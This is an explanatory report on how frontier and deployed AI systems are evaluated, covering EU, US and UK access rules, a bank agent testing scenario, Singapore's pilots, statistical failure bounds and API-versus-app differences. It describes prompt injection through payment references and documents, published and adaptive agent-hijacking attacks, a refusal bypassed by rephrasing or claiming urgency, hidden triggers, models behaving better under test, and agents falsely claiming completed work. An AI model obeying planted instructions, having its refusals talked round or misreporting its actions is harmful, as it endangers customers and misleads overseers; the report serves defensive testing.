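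The code goes further on outside evaluation than the Act. Besides testing a model themselves, signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test it for systemic risks. There are two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. A signatory can also skip it after looking early on for qualified evaluators and finding none, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

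The second exception could matter a lot, because qualified evaluators are so scarce that a developer could search in good faith and find none available.

After release, signatories also promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, which would give more evaluators helpful-only access. But the developer still chooses the evaluators before and after release, whereas the Commission would choose them under Article 92.

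### California and Britain

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise how they assessed it for catastrophic risk, what they found, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

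A large developer could comply by reporting that no third party took part. The state can't demand the model and test it. It can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking its own published framework, so it could penalize a company that promises outside testing there and doesn't deliver it. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

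The disclosure rule makes it easier to see which companies avoid outside testing, and customers and journalists can put pressure on them. It helps testers less, because they still need the developer's permission.

Britain has no equivalent of either law. UK AISI can't compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. But developers may share more with a voluntary partner than with a regulator that can fine them, and UK AISI has tested far more unreleased models than the EU AI Office is known to have tested.

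### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries are importing states, which use frontier models but host no developer that trains them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in such places in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Their sample includes Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, Chile and the EU, which they treated as a single jurisdiction. They counted a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if no company based there had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. Outside estimates put Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral below that threshold.

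The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills, and broke them down into individual provisions. They sorted these into four areas:

- assessment of systemic risks
- evaluation and verification
- bans, and ways to detect when someone breaks them
- reporting of serious incidents.

If they confirmed that a jurisdiction had nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding too. Specialists helped check the results for individual jurisdictions.

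Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance and strategies, which developers can ignore. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

The binding rules mostly cover companies that deploy or buy AI, online platforms, and firms such as banks that a regulator already supervises, rather than AI developers. About four-fifths of the authorities involved got their mandates before general-purpose AI was an issue. The bans are nearly four times more likely to concern what someone does with a system than what the system can do. A regulator usually can't enforce a ban on a use until someone has misused a model.

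The 22% counts provisions, so a minor reporting rule weighs as much as a power to take a model off the market. The figure also depends partly on how the researchers divided up each text. The study is a draft, and its data end on 30 July 2026, three days before the EU's powers took effect. Some of the gaps may close soon. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are also preparing laws.

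Even so, many of these countries would find a binding rule hard to enforce. A developer that objects to a demand can leave a small market and lose little, but the EU market is much harder to give up. Leicht, who also criticises how evaluators are funded, doubts that even the EU can enforce its rules. He argues, in Schwab and colleagues' summary, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that the US government won't let international agreements bind it.

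Other countries might benefit if the EU's AI Office found a dangerous ability while testing a model, because a developer usually sells much the same model everywhere. But the Commission has to protect business secrets, so it may not be able to share the details. Researchers disagree about whether EU rules will change how developers behave elsewhere. Some of the work that Schwab and colleagues review suggests that companies will only write fuller documents for European customers, while another analysis argues that the code of practice will become a global baseline because its safety measures apply to the model itself.

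### How Washington came to limit foreign access

In May 2026, US government testing still depended on agreements with developers. The government had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated versions of its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June promised a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order also ruled out making this a licensing system, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

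Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government didn't publish the order, but officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards.

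Then, in late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI and the administration both considered the model about as capable as Mythos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's executives said that the voluntary process in the executive order didn't exist yet.

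The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By late July UK AISI was running hacking tests on Mythos 5, so the June order hadn't blocked the institute's access for long.

The government kept some control over who could use the most sensitive models. In mid-July, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their restricted hacking programmes. The White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026), and an official told reporters that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control*). After the June order, however, companies had good reason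 to take even a polite request seriously.

In early August the Trump administration met technology companies to settle plans for a security review of AI models before their release. The review would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

### UK AISI loses access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first, although American organisations did get to test it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said that only a group of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*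 (Jones, 2026) reported the Cabinet Office's reply that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and others.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

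Washington cited security, saying it wanted to make sure that American systems were safe before the companies shared them with partners. This is a reasonable concern when models are good at hacking, because a government with early access can start fixing the weaknesses the models find. A senior official also gave a blunter reason, that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

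The policy can't have been quite that simple, because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as critically dangerous for hacking and released two days after Mythos 5.1. Perhaps the Americans had already finished with Astra, or the companies handled the policy differently. It is also not certain that the White House's request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, because the request became public more than three weeks after the release.

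Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, led the government's lobbying behind the scenes. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that UK AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). None of the American parties immediately commented when Reuters asked (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

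Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. If the interruption began with the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days.

Britain responded publicly by calling for tougher rules. Butcher reported that Narayan was about to say in a speech that AI companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves, and to announce that operators of essential services would have to report more AI-related security breaches. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had already promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safety standards. None of these measures would let UK AISI demand a model.

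### How secure is access by agreement?

Even UK AISI, with all its resources, lost access because of a request from the White House. The White House didn't need formal power against Britain. It only had to ask companies that had seen in June what export controls could do to Anthropic. Access by agreement therefore depends on the goodwill of both the developer and its home government.

The damage was probably limited for the models released on 22 September. Once a model is on general sale, UK AISI can test it as any customer could, though it would miss the chance to have problems fixed before release and might not get a version without safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was a harder case because only American organisations could use it, so UK AISI couldn't buy access after the release.

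There is no public evidence that a dangerous flaw went unnoticed because of the delay. But UK AISI had just caught a problem in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had missed, so it could plausibly have found problems in the other models too.

The official reason was about who should test first, and the White House backed down within weeks, so the episode doesn't show that Washington wants to end British testing. But letting American companies share their models again gives Britain no right to receive them, and another request could stop the testing just as quickly.

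A law like the EU's might not have solved the problem either. Under such a law, Britain could fine a company that refused to hand over a model, but a company under an American export ban would have to choose which government to disobey. For an American company, breaking the export ban would probably be riskier. The EU hasn't yet had to enforce a demand for access against an order from Washington. The EU may also have no right to demand access to a model like Mythos 5.1 at first, because the Act covers models on the EU market and Anthropic had offered this one only to organisations in the United States.

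## What can companies that deploy AI test for themselves?

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can test the product before launch and as often as it likes afterwards. It usually can't examine the model itself in much depth, because it can only send inputs and read the outputs unless the model is open-weight. But many failures that would hurt its customers depend on how the company uses the model, and it can test for those.

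### The model and the application

A deployer tests an application, which is the model plus the instructions, data, tools and permissions the company has added. The deployer wants to know whether that application does one job well enough, while a frontier evaluator wants to know what a model can do and how it tends to behave wherever people use it.

Testing a model on its own can't show how it will behave in a company's system. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, an account of its own work, the testing company Resaro reports that the same model, placed in different systems, could pass or fail tests for made-up answers depending on the structure of the prompt and the subject. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by a test of one part.

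The acceptable error rate also depends on the job. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit owned by Singapore's digital regulator, points out that a hospital can tolerate far fewer made-up answers than a staff helpdesk. And a model that is dangerously good at hacking may be harmless in an application that only summarises documents and has no network connection.

### A bank's customer-service agent

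Suppose a bank puts an AI agent on its website. The agent can read the customer's account, search the bank's policy documents, block a lost card and refund fees of up to £50. The bank can build a copy of this system with invented customers and no real money, and test the agent there.

To check for data leaks, testers log in as one invented customer and try to get another's balance, perhaps by posing as a relative or a member of staff. If every invented account contains a unique number, a simple program can search the agent's answers for numbers from other accounts. The testers also need to check which records the agent's database login can open. If it can open only the current customer's records, the agent can't look up anyone else's, whatever the model outputs.

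A fraudster could also hide instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an uploaded document or the reference line of a payment. The agent may treat "refund all fees on this account" as an order. Google and Singapore's government tried out AI agents for about four months from August 2025 and found this kind of attack to be the most prominent security risk, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026). The bank's testers can plant hundreds of such instructions and count how often the agent obeys.

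Wrong advice is harder to test for because only the bank knows the right answers to many questions about its fees and rules. Its staff have to write or at least check the test questions. A second model can mark most of the answers while staff re-mark a sample. Counting needless refusals also helps, because an agent could otherwise score well by refusing every question.

To test for misuse of tools, testers have to check what the agent did as well as what it told the customer. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, explains that an agent with a valid login and approved tools can still ignore instructions or claim to have done work it never did. So if the customer asks the agent to block a card, the tester checks whether the card is blocked and whether the agent changed anything else.

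The agent can pass a test and still be unsafe. If it gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. At 10,000 conversations a day, it would give harmful advice in about 100. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, the bank would need to test about 30,000 conversations.

The bank has to leave some questions to the developer, or to evaluators with deeper access:

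- Does the model contain a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour?
- Does it behave better when it suspects a test?
- What could it do if it stopped refusing harmful requests?
- What did the developer change in the latest version?

The bank may not care whether the model could help make a biological weapon, but a hidden trigger or a change in the model could directly affect its customers. It can rerun its own tests on each new version, though these will find only the problems it thought to test for. If the model is open-weight, the bank could also study the weights, but few banks employ people who know how.

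### What Singapore's pilots found

Singapore has published unusually detailed accounts of application testing. Between February and May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. All but one of the applications were already in use, some by a limited group.

| Application | Tester | What the tester looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical reports at a hospital | Softserve | Wrong facts and wrong recommendations for follow-up |
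| Visitor chatbot at Changi Airport | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Harmful content, made-up answers, needless refusals |
| Customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities | AIDX | Content that offends religious, cultural or racial sensitivities |
| Tool that screens job candidates | Fairly | Different results by sex and race |
| Email drafts for a bank's wealthy clients | PwC | Errors, contradictions, breaches of the bank's rules |

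The hospital test shows why it helps to see an application's intermediate results. Softserve compared the tool's final recommendation with a doctor's and also checked the facts the model had extracted from the reports. It then ran those facts through the fixed decision rules in the medical guidelines. If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. A general score for summary quality might have missed a serious error, because one wrong fact, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, can make the whole summary useless.

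Deployers worried most about accuracy, which came up in 15 of the 17 cases. Security and data leaks came up in three each. Ready-made benchmarks were little help for checking answers drawn from a company's own documents, and testers used them in only five cases. The most common difficulty, reported in 13 cases, was finding or making suitable test data. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

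Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of staff time over two to four weeks. Testing Standard Chartered's email tool, which only drafts emails for a banker to review, took much longer. In a case study for the AI Verify Foundation (2025), PwC and the bank estimated that the bank spent about 100 hours and PwC about 520, which together is almost four months of work for one person. They put the cost of using models at a few hundred dollars. The bank gave PwC 20 invented customers, two draft emails for each, and the instructions that the tool gives its model. PwC turned those instructions into a checklist, had a second model mark each draft against it, and asked human experts to check some of the marks.

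The pilot provides little evidence of how often applications fail, because the organisers chose not to see the test results. The participants were also volunteers, and most of their applications were fairly low-risk. Twelve served only staff, 12 kept a person in the loop, and just three used the model to direct an agent's work. The imaginary bank's agent, which talks to customers and moves money, would have been among the riskier cases.

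Singapore continued the work as a standing programme. The AI Verify Foundation reports that by May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors. These included a chatbot that offers children emotional support and one that advises junior doctors on treatment and doses. Under the rules in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the results still stay with the deployer and the tester unless they agree to share them.

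*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the smaller American equivalent, a NIST pilot with seven applications from five organisations.

### Who sells testing to deployers

Companies that deploy AI can test it themselves or buy testing from several kinds of supplier. Certifiers and insurers do little testing of their own, but they can give a company a reason to pay for testing.

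| Supplier | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house security team | Repeated tests with full access to the application | It judges its own employer's product |
| Security vendor | Automated attacks, monitoring, and tools that block or stop an agent | It sells the remedy for the problems it finds |
| Consultancy or specialist tester | Tests designed for one application | The deployer usually pays it and controls the results |
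| Certifier | A check that a tester or a process meets a standard | It covers only a stated scope |
| Insurer | Cover for losses, perhaps on condition of testing | It relies on other people's tests |

Certification is at an early stage. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that testing firms in Singapore's pilot wanted common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI systems (Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026)).

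A month later Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, due to open in the third quarter of 2026. PwC, Resaro, AIDX and three other firms had shown interest. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that accreditation doesn't make a tested application safe and that a test doesn't cover later changes to the application. Firms must renew their accreditation every 12 months.

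Insurers could have more influence, because a company that can't get cover may hesitate to launch. But insurers had asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that can exclude those risks has little reason to ask for tests. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments to settle the matter.

### Who bought the specialist firms

Between 2024 and 2026, larger companies bought many of the start-ups that test or protect AI applications. These are some of the main deals:

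| Date | Buyer | Firm | Price | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million (estimate) | Checking models for weaknesses |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | AI security, including red-teaming |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defences for models in use |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Filters for models and agents |
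| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Unknown | Red-teaming |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Unknown | Red-teaming |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Unknown | AI security and compliance |
| November 2026 (agreed) | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million (reported) | Red-teaming |

The prices for 2024 and 2025 come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. The 2025 dates come from a weaker source, Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) covers the August deal. Before Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Protect AI bought SydeLabs, a red-teaming firm (KMWorld's *Protect AI acquires SydeLabs, forwarding comprehensive security for GenAI and LLMs*).

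At least four firms that specialised in red-teaming have therefore lost their independence or are about to: SydeLabs, SPLX, Promptfoo and Dreadnode. Nobody seems to publish a count of the independent suppliers that remain, but there are still some. HiddenLayer raised $100 million from investors in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*), and Singapore's programme still uses several small specialists.

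The sale of a testing company to a larger supplier can help deployers. A bank that already uses CrowdStrike could add Dreadnode's tests without having to find and vet a new supplier, which can take a long time, as Standard Chartered's case shows. CrowdStrike also plans to sell a switch that works from outside the model to stop any agent. The drawback is that CrowdStrike would then sell both the protection and the test of whether it works.

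Promptfoo raises a more serious conflict, because its new owner, OpenAI, is a frontier developer. More than 125,000 developers and over 30 of the 500 largest American companies used the tool, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. OpenAI is building it into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, so a bank on that platform could end up testing OpenAI's model with OpenAI's own tool. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has said it will keep improving the free, open-source version, whose code outsiders can inspect. They would find it harder to notice if OpenAI stopped adding tests that made its own models look bad.

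### How many deployers test before launch?

No good survey answers this exactly, and the closest ones give very different figures.

In 2026, 64% of organisations surveyed by the World Economic Forum had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in 2025. That 64% consists of 40% that reviewed tools periodically and 24% that assessed them once. The 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine. They probably work for larger and better-prepared organisations than average, so the share among companies in general is likely to be lower.

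Britain's figure is much lower. About a third of the businesses in the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of those had security practices to manage its risks, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Another third of that group had no plans to introduce any. The 24% isn't the share that test AI before launch, because the group includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to test yet. "Security practices" can also mean a rule about what staff may type into a chatbot.

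Surveys by companies that sell testing warrant more caution. HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security researchers, announced that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for AI systems. Yet two-thirds of the more than 300 security leaders it surveyed said they formally test at least 61% of their systems, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Both figures can be true if "comprehensive" means testing nearly everything, but the 89% figure alone gives the impression that hardly any organisations test.

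None of the three surveys measured how good the tests were. A company that asks its chatbot 50 questions the day before launch could truthfully answer in any of the surveys that it has a process.

### What the market figures count

Forecasts for "AI assurance" can make testing look like a huge industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a projection of $276 billion worldwide by 2030, and say Britain's assurance sector provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy.

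The $276 billion figure is the highest of several sales forecasts for a market that runs from model evaluations to verification technologies, so it doesn't measure how much testing anyone can do today. The 12,500 jobs are in a British sector that includes think tanks and AI firms as well as evaluators such as Apollo Research. Partnership on AI (2026) defines assurance broadly enough to include audits, certificates and impact assessments, whether a company does the work itself or hires someone else.

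At most a few per cent of the 12,500 jobs in Britain can be in frontier testing, because only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate frontier models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also cite a government calculation that British assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 "with the right interventions". If that figure measures the same thing as today's £1 billion, the sector would have to grow almost twentyfold in a few years.

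### Could enterprise testers evaluate frontier models?

Some already do, including Gray Swan, Irregular and the consultancy Accenture. The skills overlap most in testing safeguards, because a jailbreak that works on a bank's chatbot may also work on the underlying model. Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attacks, so it could quickly check a new model for old weaknesses.

Enterprise testers are much less prepared to measure dangerous capabilities. A team that checks emails to bank clients is unlikely to include a virologist or to have a secure place to run a model without safeguards. It is also used to checking whether outputs meet a list of requirements, as PwC did with drafts, whereas a frontier evaluator has to find the most that a model can do, which takes much more computing. The computing for one round of UK AISI's narrow hacking tests costs roughly ten times as much as the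 computing for PwC's whole project.

Access would also be a new problem for these firms if they tested unreleased models, because the developer decides what to show them. A deployer can show its tester almost everything except the inside of the model. Standard Chartered handed over its tool's instructions, and the testing firm Advai improved its attacks on a fact-checking service because it knew how the service passed work from one step to the next.

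Automation could free some company testers for harder work. In the trial by Google and Singapore's government, AI agents tested chatbots for safety in various languages and formats. The agents made some errors but greatly reduced manual effort. Google sells AI agents, so it had an interest in a good result.

Deployers already learn about frontier evaluators' findings from system cards. From Gray Swan's attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra, a bank can conclude that the model won't resist every hidden instruction, and have a person approve large refunds. It can't assume that the same rate holds for its own agent.

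Much less information seems to pass the other way. The organisers of Singapore's programme publish how participants tested but not what they found, and PwC's findings on the email tool are confidential. Companies have good reasons to keep findings private, since attackers can exploit a published weakness until someone fixes it. But if one bank discovers a hidden instruction that fools its agent and tells nobody, the developer can't fix the model, and other banks that use it may have the same weakness without knowing.

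## Can a country that trains no frontier model check the ones it uses?

A country without a frontier developer can test how well released models handle its national languages, whether they get its national rules right, and whether they resist publicly known attacks. For a closed model, it can't establish what the model could do without its safeguards, how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, how the developer trained it, or how the developer uses it internally. Open-weight models are easier to check because any state can download them without asking permission.

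| Safety claim | Access needed to confirm it | What an importing state can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model works as well in the national language as in English | Black-box, plus fluent markers | Confirm it for the current version |
| It answers correctly about national laws and services | Black-box, plus officials who know the answers | Confirm it until the rules or the model change |
| It resists published attacks | Black-box | Confirm it for the attacks it tries |
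| It rarely fails in ordinary use | Black-box, plus a large random sample | Put an upper limit on the failure rate |
| It can't carry out a serious cyberattack | Helpful-only or white-box, plus specialists and a lot of computing | Disprove it, but not confirm it |
| It behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | White-box, plus records of real use | Find hints |
| It contains no hidden trigger | White-box, plus training data | Disprove it with luck |
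| The developer trained it as described | Training records and staff interviews | Very little |
| The developer uses it safely in-house | Internal logs and staff interviews | Very little |

Testers with only an ordinary account can disprove a claim that a model can't do something by getting it to do that thing once, but failed attempts don't confirm the claim.

### Languages, national rules and known attacks

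A government is often better placed than the developer to test a model on national matters. Its officials know the right answers to questions about tax deadlines or school enrolment, and it can easily find people who speak the country's language.

The United States provides a good example of how to do this, because its voting rules differ from state to state. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Before marking the ordinary questions, they used official sources to write a full correct answer to each. A language model then looked for mistakes and omissions,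 and seven analysts made the final judgement.

The models gave accurate and complete answers to ordinary questions 71% of the time in English but only 55% of the time in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, but some dropped much more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from about 64% to 40%. Many of the Spanish answers had the main fact right but left out a detail the voter needed, such as an exception.

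The models rejected the false claims about equally well in both languages. A government that tested only whether a chatbot resists misinformation in its language could therefore get a good result and miss that the same chatbot gives people incomplete instructions.

The error rates probably overstate the problem for an average state, because the researchers picked states with recent rule changes and disputes. They also asked each question only once. The gap between languages is more reliable, because the questions were the same in each language. De la Fuente and colleagues expect to find similar gaps in other languages but didn't test any. Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers and a huge amount of text online, so the gap could well be larger for a language with few speakers and little text online.

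The same approach works for political advice. In a Dutch test, chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the voter's views, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) found ChatGPT and Gemini unreliable at matching Hungarian voters to parties.

Testing resistance to known attacks takes even less local knowledge. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre tested this open-weight Chinese model against 31 published attacks that try to hijack an AI agent through an email, a calendar event or a document. It used one set of cases to find the best attack for each situation and a separate set to measure how often that attack worked. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

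CAISI also used a program that kept adapting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as American models. A ministry that ran only the published attacks would have seen a perfect score and missed this weakness to adaptive attacks, which real attackers also use.

How testers phrase a request can matter just as much. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on a browser's code, with no obviously malicious purpose, it refused none.

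### What 3,000 good answers prove

Suppose a ministry wants to put a chatbot on its website. It tests the chatbot with 3,000 prompts representative of what citizens will ask and finds no harmful answers. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

To see why, call the failure rate *p* and the number of prompts *n*. If each answer is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

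(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small failure rates, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 prompts. If the true rate were higher, the ministry would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

| Prompts with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
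| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

To show that the chatbot fails less than once in 100,000 conversations, the ministry needs to run about 300,000 prompts without a failure. One failure in *n* prompts raises the upper limit on the failure rate by more than half, to about 4.7/*n*.

The ministry needs the full number of prompts for each language it wants to check separately, or 1.2 million for four official languages. If it doesn't separate them, a good overall result can hide a serious problem in one language. For example, if 5% of citizens write in a minority language, only about 150 of the 3,000 prompts will be in that language, and the upper limit for those speakers is 2%.

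Marking the answers may be harder than collecting them. At one minute per answer, one person would need 5,000 hours to mark 300,000 answers, or almost three years of full-time work. The ministry would probably have a second model do most of the marking. But if that model misses one failure in five, the upper limit on the failure rate rises by a quarter. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, staff have 3,000 false alarms to check.

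Only rare failures require this much work to detect. If a chatbot gets a third of voting questions wrong, 50 questions are plenty to reveal the problem.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The prompts are a random sample of what people will ask.
- A failure on one prompt doesn't make a failure on another more likely.
- The markers catch every failure.
- The model, its instructions and its filters stay the same.
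- The model treats test prompts like real ones.

The second assumption is easy to break by accident. The ministry might write 100 questions and have a program reword each one 30 times. If all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, the ministry has in effect run only 100 tests, and the upper limit is 3%.

Adversaries break the first assumption because they choose their prompts. A strange sequence of words may make the chatbot fail every time, even though ordinary citizens would type it only once in ten million conversations. A random sample will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it a thousand times a day. The ministry therefore needs red-teaming as well as sampling, and red-teaming doesn't produce a neat upper limit on the failure rate.

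The fourth assumption fails when the developer updates the system. A developer can change a closed model, or the filters around it, without changing the product's name. The 300,000 answers then describe a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A ministry could repeat a few hundred of its prompts every day to catch large changes, but it would have to redo the full test to re-establish its original upper limit.

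### The model behind the app

A test can also go wrong because the system tested isn't quite the one the public uses. Testers usually reach a model through its API, which lets software send thousands of questions. The public uses an app or website, where the developer may add instructions, filters and safeguards.

This difference led to a dispute just before the US midterm elections in November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a study of seven chatbots and search tools. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

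According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

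Anthropic objected that IFPG had used an API for part of the research, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API with its answers on the web and found them similar.

Both positions are reasonable. De la Fuente and colleagues, who used APIs for five of their six models, also warn that voters may see different answers in the apps. In 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that the consumer versions of Claude and ChatGPT were sometimes more accurate than the API versions. IFPG answered the objection the right way, by checking for a difference, but its comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge how thorough it was.

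Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently updated the default instructions for Claude on its website to improve answers to requests for voting advice. A test through the API wouldn't necessarily detect that update, or one that made the website's answers worse.

A ministry should test whatever its citizens will use. If it builds its own service on the API, it should test that service, but to learn what answers people get from ChatGPT at home, it has to test the app, which is much slower. Meta doesn't offer an API comparable to the others, so de la Fuente and colleagues had to test its chatbot by hand. They created new accounts, used software that made them appear to be in the right state, reset the chatbot's memory after every question and copied out the answers. They did this 400 times, but nobody could do it by hand 300,000 times.

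As a practical compromise, the ministry can send the large sample through the API and a few hundred of the same questions through the app. If the two sets of answers differ noticeably, it can't apply the API results to the public product.

Testers should also hold conversations instead of asking single questions. NPR posed as three New York voters with different political views and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, so a test that stopped after one question would have found only refusals. NPR got past most of them by adding that the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, four of the five chatbots had given lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters.

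OpenAI complained that the experiment was designed to get a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That criticism is fair if the aim is to estimate how often the problem occurs, but much weaker if the aim is to test whether the refusals can be bypassed.

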